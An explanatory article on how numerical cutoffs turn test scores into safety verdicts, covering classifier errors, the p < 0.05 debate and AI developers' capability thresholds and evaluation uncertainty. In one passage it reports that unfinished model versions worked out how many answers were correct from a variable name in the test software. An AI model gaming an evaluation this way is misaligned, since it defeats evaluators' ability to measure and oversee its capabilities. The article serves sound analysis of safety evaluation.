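# How arbitrary cutoffs decide whether an AI system is judged dangerous

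## How a score becomes a verdict

A cutoff is a fixed number that people compare a measurement against to reach a yes-or-no decision. Doctors use one to decide who counts as overweight, and scientific journals have long used one to decide which results count as significant. The people who build, test and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) use cutoffs to judge whether a system, or a request to it, is dangerous. Most of their measurements fall on a continuous scale, such as the percentage of test questions a model answers correctly, but most of their decisions are yes-or-no, such as whether to release a model.

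First, a test, a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) or a detector assigns a number, the *score*, to a model, a text or an event. A person or a program then compares the score with the cutoff, which textbooks often call a threshold or a cutpoint. The result is a *verdict*, such as "dangerous", "toxic", "block" or "alarm". Finally, someone acts on the verdict, for example by adding safeguards or refusing a request.

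AI safety uses cutoffs in many places. Developers of the most capable models publish safety frameworks, policies on which dangers they test for and what they do about the results. A framework usually describes in words a level of dangerous ability, a *capability threshold*, at which the developer will add safeguards or stop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ties one of its capability thresholds to a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Evaluators then choose a measurable test result, an *indicator*, as a sign that a model has reached or is near the threshold. Legislators have used the amount of training computation to decide which models a law covers. Researchers who test models for abusive language count an output as toxic when an automatic score passes a set value. Companies run classifiers that block dangerous requests, and engineers who monitor for unusual behavior must choose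 the level at which a detector raises an alarm.

### Ten requests and three cutoffs

Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson for programmers, uses a spam filter to explain how a score is compared with a cutoff. One email scores 0.99 and another 0.51. With a cutoff of 0.5, both go to the spam folder. With a cutoff of 0.95, only the first does. The same comparison applies to requests sent to an AI system. Suppose a classifier gives each of ten requests a score between 0 and 1 for the probability that it is dangerous, and experts later establish which ones were. The figures below are invented.

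| Request | Score | In fact | Verdict at 0.30 | Verdict at 0.50 | Verdict at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | dangerous | block | block | block |
| B | 0.85 | dangerous | block | block | block |
| C | 0.75 | harmless | block | block | allow |
| D | 0.65 | dangerous | block | block | allow |
| E | 0.55 | harmless | block | block | allow |
| F | 0.45 | dangerous | block | allow | allow |
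| G | 0.35 | harmless | block | allow | allow |
| H | 0.25 | harmless | allow | allow | allow |
| I | 0.15 | harmless | allow | allow | allow |
| J | 0.05 | harmless | allow | allow | allow |

The same classifier makes different errors on the same requests depending on the cutoff. At a cutoff of 0.50, it blocks five requests. Two of them, C and E, are *false positives*, harmless cases judged dangerous. Request F is a *false negative*, a dangerous case judged harmless. Raising the cutoff to 0.80 removes both false positives but lets D and F through, which makes two false negatives. Lowering it to 0.30 catches every dangerous request but produces three false positives, C, E and G.

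Engineers usually express these counts as rates. Google gives the standard formulas. The *true positive rate* is the share of dangerous cases that get the verdict "dangerous" (true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives). The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that get the same verdict (false positives divided by the sum of false positives and true negatives). *Precision* is the share of "dangerous" verdicts that are right (true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false positives).

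| Cutoff | False positives | False negatives | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3 | 0 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| 0.50 | 2 | 1 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| 0.80 | 0 | 2 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 6 (0%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |

Raising the cutoff can never add false positives or remove false negatives. An ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible cutoff. Some cutoffs are still poor compromises. Here, 0.50 is worse than 0.40, at which the classifier would block A to F with the same two false positives but no false negatives. Google's lesson warns more generally against using 0.5 as a default, because it is unsuitable when one kind of error is more harmful than the other or when the two classes differ greatly in size.

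Overall accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a cutoff. It is 70 percent at cutoffs of 0.30 and 0.50 and rises to 80 percent at 0.80, even though the 0.80 cutoff lets half of the dangerous requests through. Accuracy is more misleading when danger is rare. If one case in a hundred is dangerous, a program that labels every case harmless is 99 percent accurate but misses every dangerous case.

The *base rate*, the share of all cases that are truly dangerous, is four in ten in the invented data. Real base rates are usually far lower. The difference matters most for precision, because when nearly all cases are harmless, even a small false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones.

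The effect of a cutoff also depends on the scores' calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. *Calibration*, by Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), counts a medical risk estimate of 10 percent as right if 10 in 100 of the patients who receive it have or develop the disease. The ten invented scores average 0.50, while the base rate is 0.40. The five highest scores average 0.75, but only three of those five requests are dangerous. The five lowest average 0.25, and one of those requests is dangerous. The classifier therefore seems to overstate the danger, although ten cases are far too few to be sure. The paper cites a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve.

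Poor calibration can change the verdicts without changing the order of the cases. If someone halved every score in the table, the ranking would stay the same, but a cutoff of 0.50 would block nothing. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study that checked two formulas for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease on 2 million British patients. The formulas were almost equally good at ranking patients. Doctors traditionally treat a risk of 20 percent or more as high. With that cutoff, one formula would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the other, which overestimated risk, would select 206. A cutoff copied from one test to another may therefore represent a different level of risk.

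### What "arbitrary" can mean

People who call a cutoff arbitrary may be making different complaints. The simplest is that nobody gave a reason for the number. Cutoffs often go unexplained even in fields with long experience of measurement. A systematic review, *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression*, found that 67 of 118 medical studies had cut at least one continuous measurement into categories, and that 56 of those 67 gave no rationale. An unexplained number may still be a good one, but outsiders can't check it. The person drawing the line may also lack the information needed to give a reason. In *Line Drawing in the Dark*, the legal scholar Kolber points out that jurors must decide whether conduct was extremely reckless without knowing either the precedents or the sentence that will follow from their answer.

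A cutoff can also be arbitrary because it is a convention. A line has to go somewhere, and people settle on a value because it is round or because others already use it. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (Altman and Royston, 2006) gives the example of a body mass index above 25 for "overweight", and notes that researchers usually split age at a multiple of five or ten. The usual cutoff for statistical significance is also a convention. In 1929 the statistician R. A. Fisher called a chance of one in twenty "an arbitrary, but convenient, level of significance", in a passage reprinted in *On the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing* (2023). Studies that share a cutoff are easier to compare, and a researcher who has to use the customary number cannot pick the one that gives the most pleasing result. But people can keep using a convention after any reason for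 it has gone. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) quotes the mathematician George Cobb, who described a circle in which universities teach the one-in-twenty rule because scientists and journal editors use it, and scientists use it because they learned it at university.

The most basic objection to cutoffs is that some quantities rise continuously, so even a carefully chosen cutoff marks no real division. *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (Kolber, 2016) calls a relationship smooth when a gradual change in one thing produces a gradual change in another, as when turning the knob of a dimmer switch brightens a light. Kolber criticizes criminal law for attaching abrupt consequences to small differences. He accepts that the law must draw lines, but a court could give people who barely cross a line a sentence that reflects how little they crossed it by. A safety team could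 likewise respond to a score just above its cutoff with extra checks, and reserve the full set of restrictions for scores well above it.

These complaints call for different answers. Publishing the reasoning behind a cutoff addresses the complaint that the number is unexplained, but the scores still form a continuum with no natural break. Even without a break, some cutoffs can be better than others. The scores in the invented data are evenly spaced, but someone who knows the consequences of each kind of error would have good grounds to prefer one cutoff to another.

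### What two classes lose

A verdict contains less information than the score behind it. At a cutoff of 0.50, requests A (0.95) and E (0.55) get the same verdict, while E and F get opposite verdicts although their scores differ by only 0.10. Statisticians call converting a continuous measurement into two classes dichotomizing, and they have worked out what is lost. *Quantifying the impact of different approaches for handling continuous predictors* (Collins, Ogundimu and colleagues, 2016) calls the practice "widely discredited" as a way of handling data, but researchers still do it often, partly because it is simple.

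*Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression* (Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei, 2006) gives the fullest account of what is lost when a measurement is split in two. Splitting a normally distributed (bell-shaped) measurement at the median reduces statistical efficiency as much as discarding about a third of the data. For an exponentially distributed measurement, in which low values are common and high ones increasingly rare, the same split is equivalent to discarding more than half. Royston and colleagues also reanalyzed a trial of the drug azathioprine in 207 patients with a chronic liver disease, 105 of whom died. A model that kept age and bilirubin level (a blood measurement that strongly predicts survival) continuous explained 31 percent more of the variation in survival than a model that split both at the median.

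How the analysts handled bilirubin even changed the apparent effect of the drug, azathioprine. Bilirubin levels differed slightly between the treated and untreated groups, so a fair comparison had to adjust for them. When the analysts split bilirubin into two classes at the median, azathioprine appeared to cut the death rate by 24 percent, with a p-value of 0.17. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one under a specified assumption, usually that there is no effect.) When they treated bilirubin as a continuous quantity on a logarithmic scale, the estimated reduction was 39 percent and the p-value was 0.014. Only the second result is significant by the customary threshold of 0.05. Royston and colleagues call the trial a rather extreme example, because chance had left the two groups unusually unbalanced.

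Searching the data for the best cutoff makes the problem worse. Trying many cutoffs and keeping the one with the smallest p-value raises the risk of a false positive from the nominal 5 percent to between 25 and 50 percent. The chosen value is also unstable. Royston and colleagues split the liver patients at random into two halves 50 times and looked for the best age cutoff in each half. In 41 of the 50 repetitions, it was about 52 years in one half and about 65 in the other, so a patient aged 60 would be "old" in one and "young" in the other. The cutoff of 0.40 in the invented data is similarly unstable, since it looks best partly because of which ten requests happened to arrive. Such choices accumulate across a field. Breast cancer researchers, for example, used 19 different cutoffs for a single tumor measurement.

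*Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guide for cancer researchers, rightly says that decisions require categories but statistical analysis does not. A doctor, for example, must either treat a patient or not. Royston and colleagues accordingly advise researchers to combine all measurements into a continuous risk score and to apply cutoffs only to that score, as the last step. However, *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, a study of a coronary care unit, reasonably argues that a continuous model may be unstable when few events have been recorded, and that cutoffs set in advance on clinical grounds can then be a workable compromise. Evaluators of dangerous AI abilities are in a similar position, since there are hardly any catastrophes from which to estimate a curve.

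### The dispute over p < 0.05

Statisticians have long argued about the cutoff for p-values, and the argument has produced a distinction that applies to any score. In the American Statistical Association's 2016 statement, Wasserstein and Lazar warned against reducing inference to "bright-line" rules such as p < 0.05, because a conclusion does not become true on one side of the line and false on the other. They also granted that practical decisions often require a yes or a no. In the American College of Cardiology's *The Fading Bright Line of p < 0.05* (2016), Wasserstein distinguished a line for making decisions from a line in how much people can learn from the evidence. P-values of 0.049 and 0.051 provide almost the same evidence, even if a regulator must approve one drug and reject the other.

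Some critics went further and wanted to retire the term "statistical significance" altogether. Amrhein, Greenland and McShane (2019), in *Scientists rise up against statistical significance*, collected more than 800 signatures for a call to end hyped claims and the dismissal of possibly crucial effects. They blamed "dichotomania", as EASE's *Down with dichotomous statistical significance* (2019) reports. A task force of senior statisticians responded in the American Statistical Association's *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability*, defending p-values and significance tests as useful tools. It held that cutoffs help when someone has to act, but that whoever needs one should define it explicitly, based on the goals of the study and the consequences of a wrong decision.

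Fisher's one-in-twenty level came close to meeting that condition in its original setting, a continuing series of experiments to screen farming methods. A false positive did little harm because others would soon repeat the trial and drop a method that did not work, but a false negative could lead researchers to abandon a useful improvement. Fisher used the level to decide which experiments to ignore, and regarded a finding as established only when a well-designed experiment would rarely fail to reach that level. Later researchers kept the number but often dropped the repetition, applying it to single studies in which nobody would catch the error.

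## From a described danger to a number on a test

To apply a capability threshold, a developer has to decide which test results match its wording. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two biological thresholds. The lower one covers AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons, but no test measures significant help directly.

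Developers usually take several steps to turn a described danger into a threshold on a test. They start with a threat model, an account of how someone could use an AI system to cause severe harm. They ask what stops people from causing that harm today, choose tests of the skill those people lack, and often have human experts take the same tests for comparison. A model that outscores the experts may have reached the threshold.

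### The wording of the thresholds

Anthropic's policy is now at version 3.4, from July 2026. Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. The thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are older. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting the document in August 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's highest levels. OpenAI still used the 2025 wording to judge GPT-6 Astra in September.

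| Company | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | *Lower:* significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. *Upper:* replaces the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new weapons of that kind. | No threshold |
| OpenAI | *High:* gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. *Critical:* enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full engineering cycle for a biological threat without human intervention. | *High:* automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable security flaws. *Critical:* finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal. |
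| Google | *Tracked:* helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant, but not severe, harm. *Critical:* helps the same actors enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. | *Critical:* helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. |

Google's biological thresholds also cover radiological and nuclear weapons.

The same model can be above one company's threshold and below another's, partly because the companies use different starting points to measure *uplift*, the usual term for what a model adds to a person's existing abilities. A later starting point leaves less for a new model to add. For its High biological threshold, OpenAI measures uplift against the tools of 2021. Google measures it against a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for its upper threshold, against a world with only the best AI models of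 2023.

Some of the vaguer terms have definitions. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic gives the example of a well-resourced team with millions of dollars and recent graduates of top doctoral programs. But the thresholds give no figure for "significantly", "meaningful" or "sufficient", the words that determine how much help a system can give before it crosses them.

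Google also sets *alert thresholds* to warn it before a model reaches a critical level, because a model could become dangerous between full assessments. An alert threshold may combine test results with expert opinion and other evidence. When a model reaches one, Google examines how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually includes safeguards. If Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may instead be to move the alert threshold. That makes sense if the first setting was too cautious, but it means outsiders can't easily predict what an alert will lead to. The Tracked level for biology, which Google added in 2026, covers less severe harm and calls for proportionate safeguards.

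### Four tests of laboratory skill

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the company's biological cutoffs and the origin of each. The High threshold concerns help for novices. OpenAI hypothesizes that one of the main obstacles for novices is laboratory skill, especially the tacit knowledge that scientists acquire through practice and the ability to work out why an experiment failed. It therefore gave Astra four written tests of these skills.

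| Test | Questions | Cutoff | Basis of the cutoff | Astra's raw score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 80th percentile of 36 virologists (estimate) | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | Experts' most common answers | 63.3% | 90.0% |
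| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The cutoffs range from 31 to 80 percent because the tests differ in difficulty. OpenAI did not have an exact figure for the virology test, so it used results from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. SecureBio had reported an average of 22.1 percent among the virologists and a 78th-percentile score of 30.8 percent, which OpenAI rounded to 31. Astra scored so far above the cutoff that the rounding made no difference. But the panels are small, and with 12 scientists, the 80th percentile depends on roughly the third- and fourth-best scores.

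The choice of the 80th percentile is harder to justify than the arithmetic. Expert performance is a convenient reference point, but nothing in the threat model implies that danger begins there. OpenAI's threshold concerns what a novice can do with a model's help, while the cutoffs compare the model's own answers with those of good experts. A model might beat most virologists on a written test and still be unable to guide a beginner through a delicate procedure, or score below most of them and still teach a beginner a great deal.

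The result also depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. It trains its models to refuse some questions about biology, so the raw scores may understate their knowledge of the subject. OpenAI therefore also calculates an upper bound by counting every refusal as a correct answer. This changed the verdict on the tacit-knowledge test, which has a cutoff of 80 percent. Astra's raw score corresponds to 38 correct answers out of 60, or about 63 percent, but its adjusted score corresponds to 54, or 90 percent. SecureBio, in its own tests of Astra, excludes refused questions. That method would give about 86 percent here, also above the cutoff, assuming that none of the 16 refusals had earned credit in the raw score.

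OpenAI's rule is cautious, but it means that training a model to refuse more often raises its danger score. A model that refused every question would score 100 percent. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's adjusted scores to its safety training rather than to greater ability.

Three of the four adjusted scores were above their cutoffs, and OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High. It gave no general rule for combining the tests, such as how many cutoffs a model must exceed to be rated High. It also suspected that two of the three tests on which Astra exceeded the cutoff, the tacit-knowledge test and the one on unpublished protocols, had become too easy to distinguish between current models, and it was considering retiring them. Without those two, only one of the two remaining scores would be above its cutoff. OpenAI called the rating precautionary and said that further studies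 of people working in real laboratories might change it.

### The upper biological thresholds

OpenAI's Critical threshold covers AI help for experts who want to create something new. The company could not simply reuse its tests of laboratory skill, so it tested whether Astra could predict the results of biological design experiments. It relied mostly on expert opinion to decide which score would be worrying.

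| What the model predicts | Measure | Cutoff | Astra's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether variants of a virus shell will package well | Rank correlation | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How mutations change the function of a human protein | R² (share of variation explained) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How bacteria-infecting viruses and their hosts' DNA will mutate | Prediction error (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

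The table includes results from a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI had not trained to refuse dangerous requests. All four cutoffs are provisional. For the last three tests, OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts and held internal discussions, and it acknowledged that setting a cutoff was difficult. For the mutation test, it also used a simple statistical forecast as a baseline.

Two of the cutoffs are 0.60, but one applies to R² and the other to correlation. The R² cutoff is stricter because it requires a correlation of at least 0.77 between predictions and results. Astra missed most of the cutoffs by a wide margin, so moderate changes to them would not have changed those results. It came closer on the virus-shell test, where a cutoff of 0.50 would have put it above the line, along with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529.

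OpenAI had replaced two older tests after finding weaknesses in them. In one, a model had to pick the only protein in a group of five that would bind to a target. OpenAI did not tell the models how many correct answers there were, but some unfinished versions of the models worked it out from the name of a variable in the test software. The other test used a computer model's predictions to judge designs, so a high score might only have shown that an AI system had learned to imitate that model's mistakes. Both tests had cutoffs based on a survey of 20 experts, whose judgment could not make up for these flaws.

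Anthropic's upper threshold shows how much can depend on wording. The 2025 version, reproduced in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), concerned substantial help for the weapons programs of moderately resourced states and gave "substantially accelerating existing processes" as an example. Read literally, that could include a model that only saves weapons scientists a great deal of routine work. Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. It now requires that a well-resourced team could use the model to develop and deploy a weapon for which it would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

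In November 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2, the latest model it has judged against this threshold, had not reached it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which participants used the model on scientific tasks, including one on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage task, 13 said they could not have finished it within 16 hours without the model. But no report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new an idea was or which technical details mattered.

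A cutoff based on time saved would have put Mythos 5.2 much closer to the threshold than its predecessor, while one based on feasibility might have left it far away. Anthropic reached its verdict by weighing the results together. Mowshowitz, who writes regular commentaries on AI, agreed with the verdict but wanted to know what result would have changed it. He also doubted that the method would catch a sudden leap in ability in advance. His complaint is fair because people outside the company still cannot tell how close a model is to the threshold, even though the current wording describes the danger more precisely than the 2025 version did.

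### When a developer cannot rule the danger out

A developer that is unsure whether a model has reached a threshold can apply the safeguards anyway. This precautionary classification reverses the burden of proof, because the developer asks whether the tests rule out the danger instead of whether they confirm it.

In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the lower weapons threshold, so it announced stronger measures as a precaution in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025). These measures made it harder to steal the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) and limited its use for developing weapons. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a precautionary High rating for biology later that year and did the same for Astra in 2026.

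One way to test for this kind of help is an uplift trial, in which researchers give people a task and compare the results of those who use the model with the results of those who don't. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that Anthropic used uplift trials with novices to assess Claude 3.7 Sonnet, along with tests of the model's ability to automate work on acquiring pathogens. An uplift trial is closer to the wording of the threshold than an exam is, because it measures people's performance and not just the model's, but it still needs cutoffs. If researchers rule out the danger below one level of uplift and consider it confirmed above a higher one, a result between the two leaves the decision to judgment or a precautionary rule.

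Precaution leads to more false positives, and how much disruption they cause depends on what the verdict triggers. Anthropic expected its 2025 measures to make Claude refuse questions only on a very narrow set of topics. OpenAI's Critical rating can be far more disruptive, since the company's framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra's cyber abilities had reached the Critical level. Without waiting for a firm finding, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's agentic uses, in which the model acts on its own over many steps. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical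 threshold. By then the company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards, which it now judged sufficient for release.

The evidence included several test scores, but OpenAI named no score that would have settled the question. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score cannot show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test, and OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned about some of the flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test with newly disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws.

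OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack real software without their guidance. According to OpenAI, Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that release. It also gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

Results from Irregular, an outside security laboratory, make the verdict less obvious. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. One route to the Critical level requires a model to find and exploit flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's demonstrations covered a browser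 and an operating system, and the threshold does not define "many". The other route, devising new attack strategies against hardened targets, doesn't specify a number. OpenAI had good reason not to wait for dozens of successful attacks, though a stricter reader could have called the case unproven.

### A threshold that only some companies have

A verdict also depends on whether the developer has set a threshold at all. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared the three companies' cyber thresholds in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* and found that Anthropic had none. In 2025, Anthropic's policy described sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but left the exact threshold open. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the category without setting a threshold. The July version lists two thresholds on weapons, followed by thresholds for misaligned AI systems and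 automated research.

Anthropic still tests its models for cyber abilities, but as Anterola and colleagues point out, no result commits it to adding safeguards under this policy. An Anthropic model could match Astra on every cyber test without crossing a formal cyber threshold, while OpenAI would have to treat the same model as Critical. Comparing companies by how many thresholds their models have crossed would therefore make Anthropic's models look safer than they are.

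Anthropic restricts cyber uses despite the lack of a threshold. It offers its latest model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz describes as the same underlying system. Fable 5.2 has stricter safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. But outsiders have no published standard for judging when Anthropic should restrict cyber uses or how strict it should be.

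OpenAI's High threshold for cyber risk depends on what a model can do, while Google's cyber threshold depends on how much harm the model would add. Anterola and colleagues conclude that a model could meet OpenAI's High level without triggering Google's threshold. Suppose a model can automate attacks on well-defended companies, but criminals can already buy tools that do nearly as much. OpenAI's wording would cover the model, but Google would have to consider how much harm it adds. Google kept the wording of its cyber threshold in its April 2026 revision. It has no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level.

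The industry has begun to look for common ground. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, chose cyber for its first report on safety frameworks in a single area of risk, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Anterola and colleagues think a shared minimum is feasible near OpenAI's High level, where the two companies describe roughly the same harm. There is nothing yet to align at the Critical level.

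### Benchmarks and judgment

Some developers rely more directly on benchmarks, standard tests that allow comparisons between models. METR examined 12 companies' policies in December 2025 and found capability thresholds in nine. It singled out the policies of xAI and Magic, which develops coding models, for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks. xAI's policy presented numerical thresholds and metrics that it "may utilize" to manage risk. Magic also described four kinds of threat and promised to develop detailed tests of dangerous abilities before deploying its most advanced models.

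If a limit is just a benchmark score, other people can run the test and check the verdict. But a general test may measure skills that have little to do with the danger, and a specialized one can quickly become too easy. OpenAI retired both of the automated tests it had used for its High cyber level for that reason. A company that had written a score on one of those tests into its policy would have had to either keep an uninformative cutoff or change the rule.

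Microsoft preferred thresholds described in words, arguing that they offer flexibility while the understanding of AI risks is still developing. Anthropic similarly says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. Its recommendations therefore call for a strong argument that the risk is low, based on whatever evidence is available at the time. Anthropic admits that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument. Google also acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

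Developers have practical reasons for using proxies, which are substitute tests that measure something related to the danger. Nobody can responsibly test a model by having novices build a biological weapon. For its coronavirus test, OpenAI used data from experiments with viruses that could not replicate, and it concedes that the task is less relevant to the threat than the design problem it stands in for. Cost and speed also matter. OpenAI explained in 2025 that it was releasing models more often and needed tests it could repeat quickly, with occasional deeper studies to check whether those tests were still informative.

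The need to measure also affects which dangers get a threshold. OpenAI tracks an ability most closely only if the company can build or adopt tests that measure the potential for severe harm. It puts some other abilities, such as helping with nuclear weapons or evading safeguards, in a separate research category that has no High or Critical thresholds. A serious danger can end up there because it is hard to test.

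Test scores are only one input to the final verdict. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Unlike a fixed cutoff, such a group can allow for a leaked answer or an outdated test. It can also rationalize a convenient conclusion, and its company has a commercial interest in the result.

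Anterola and colleagues criticize companies for setting thresholds ad hoc, with little justification, and for relying on internal tests that outsiders cannot easily check. They favor deriving common minimum thresholds from expected harm, but when they tried to do this for biology, they found too little evidence to support a number. For now, biological cutoffs will probably still be based on expert scores and surveys, which makes it more important for companies to publish them, as OpenAI did with Astra.

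Regulators have started to ask for more openness. METR quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. California requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. Anthropic goes further and recommends that third parties, ideally with authority over all leading developers, decide whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate.

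## How chance and test conditions move a model across the line

A capability score is an estimate based on one set of questions or attempts, under conditions the evaluator chose. If the evaluator draws new questions or gives the model more time, the score can cross the cutoff even though neither the model nor the cutoff has changed.

### Error bars on a test score

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions on a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. A model that gets 60 percent right on one sample might get 55 or 65 percent on another. The *standard error* measures the typical size of this variation. For questions marked right or wrong, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. The score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a 95 percent confidence interval, which means that if the test were repeated many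 times, about 95 percent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value.

GPT-6 Astra's adjusted score was below the cutoff on one of OpenAI's four tests of laboratory skill. It scored 45.4 percent on finding errors in published protocols, where the cutoff is 54 percent. That test has 108 questions, so the standard error is 4.8 points and the 95 percent interval runs from 36 to almost 55 percent. The cutoff is just inside that interval, so the test doesn't clearly show that Astra is below it. The cutoff is also uncertain, because it comes from the scores of only 19 scientists. On the virology test, Astra's raw score was almost 25 points above the cutoff and the standard error was under 3 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

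This formula assumes that the questions are independent. Many tests ask several questions about the same passage or problem, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller recalculated the standard errors of Anthropic models' scores on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test gives about as much information as 1,000 independent questions would. On another reading test, the correction raised the standard error by only 10 percent. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) reports a larger effect for repeated trials of the same games, where the corrected intervals were typically about four times as wide. A safety test with many attempts at a few hacking tasks could understate its standard error in the same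 way.

Evaluators can reduce the noise by having the model answer each question several times. In Miller's example, where the questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. Unlimited repetition would cut it by two thirds at most, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

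The textbook interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which holds for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests for which they knew the model's true ability. With 100 questions, the nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time, and smaller tests did worse. When a model gets every question wrong, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

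(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95 percent.

The Wilson interval is centered closer to 50 percent than the raw score is, and never extends below 0 or above 100 percent. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that catches 88 percent of 30 positive cases. The textbook interval for its true positive rate is 76 to nearly 100 percent, while the Wilson interval is 72 to 96 percent.

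The formula used to calculate a confidence interval can decide whether a score is clearly above its cutoff. Astra's adjusted score on the tacit-knowledge test was 54 out of 60, or 90 percent, against a cutoff of 80 percent. The textbook interval is 82 to 98 percent, which excludes the cutoff, but the Wilson interval starts at 79.9 percent, just below it. Neither interval accounts for the larger uncertainty about whether Astra would have correctly answered the questions it refused.

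### Ten attempts at a simulated attack

Some important safety tests have far fewer trials. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. One, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Most models in the published results had ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues list six completions for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and two for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives three for GPT-5.5.

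| Completions in ten attempts | Model | 95% Wilson interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% to 28% |
| 2 | GPT-5.5, as listed by Anterola and colleagues | 6% to 51% |
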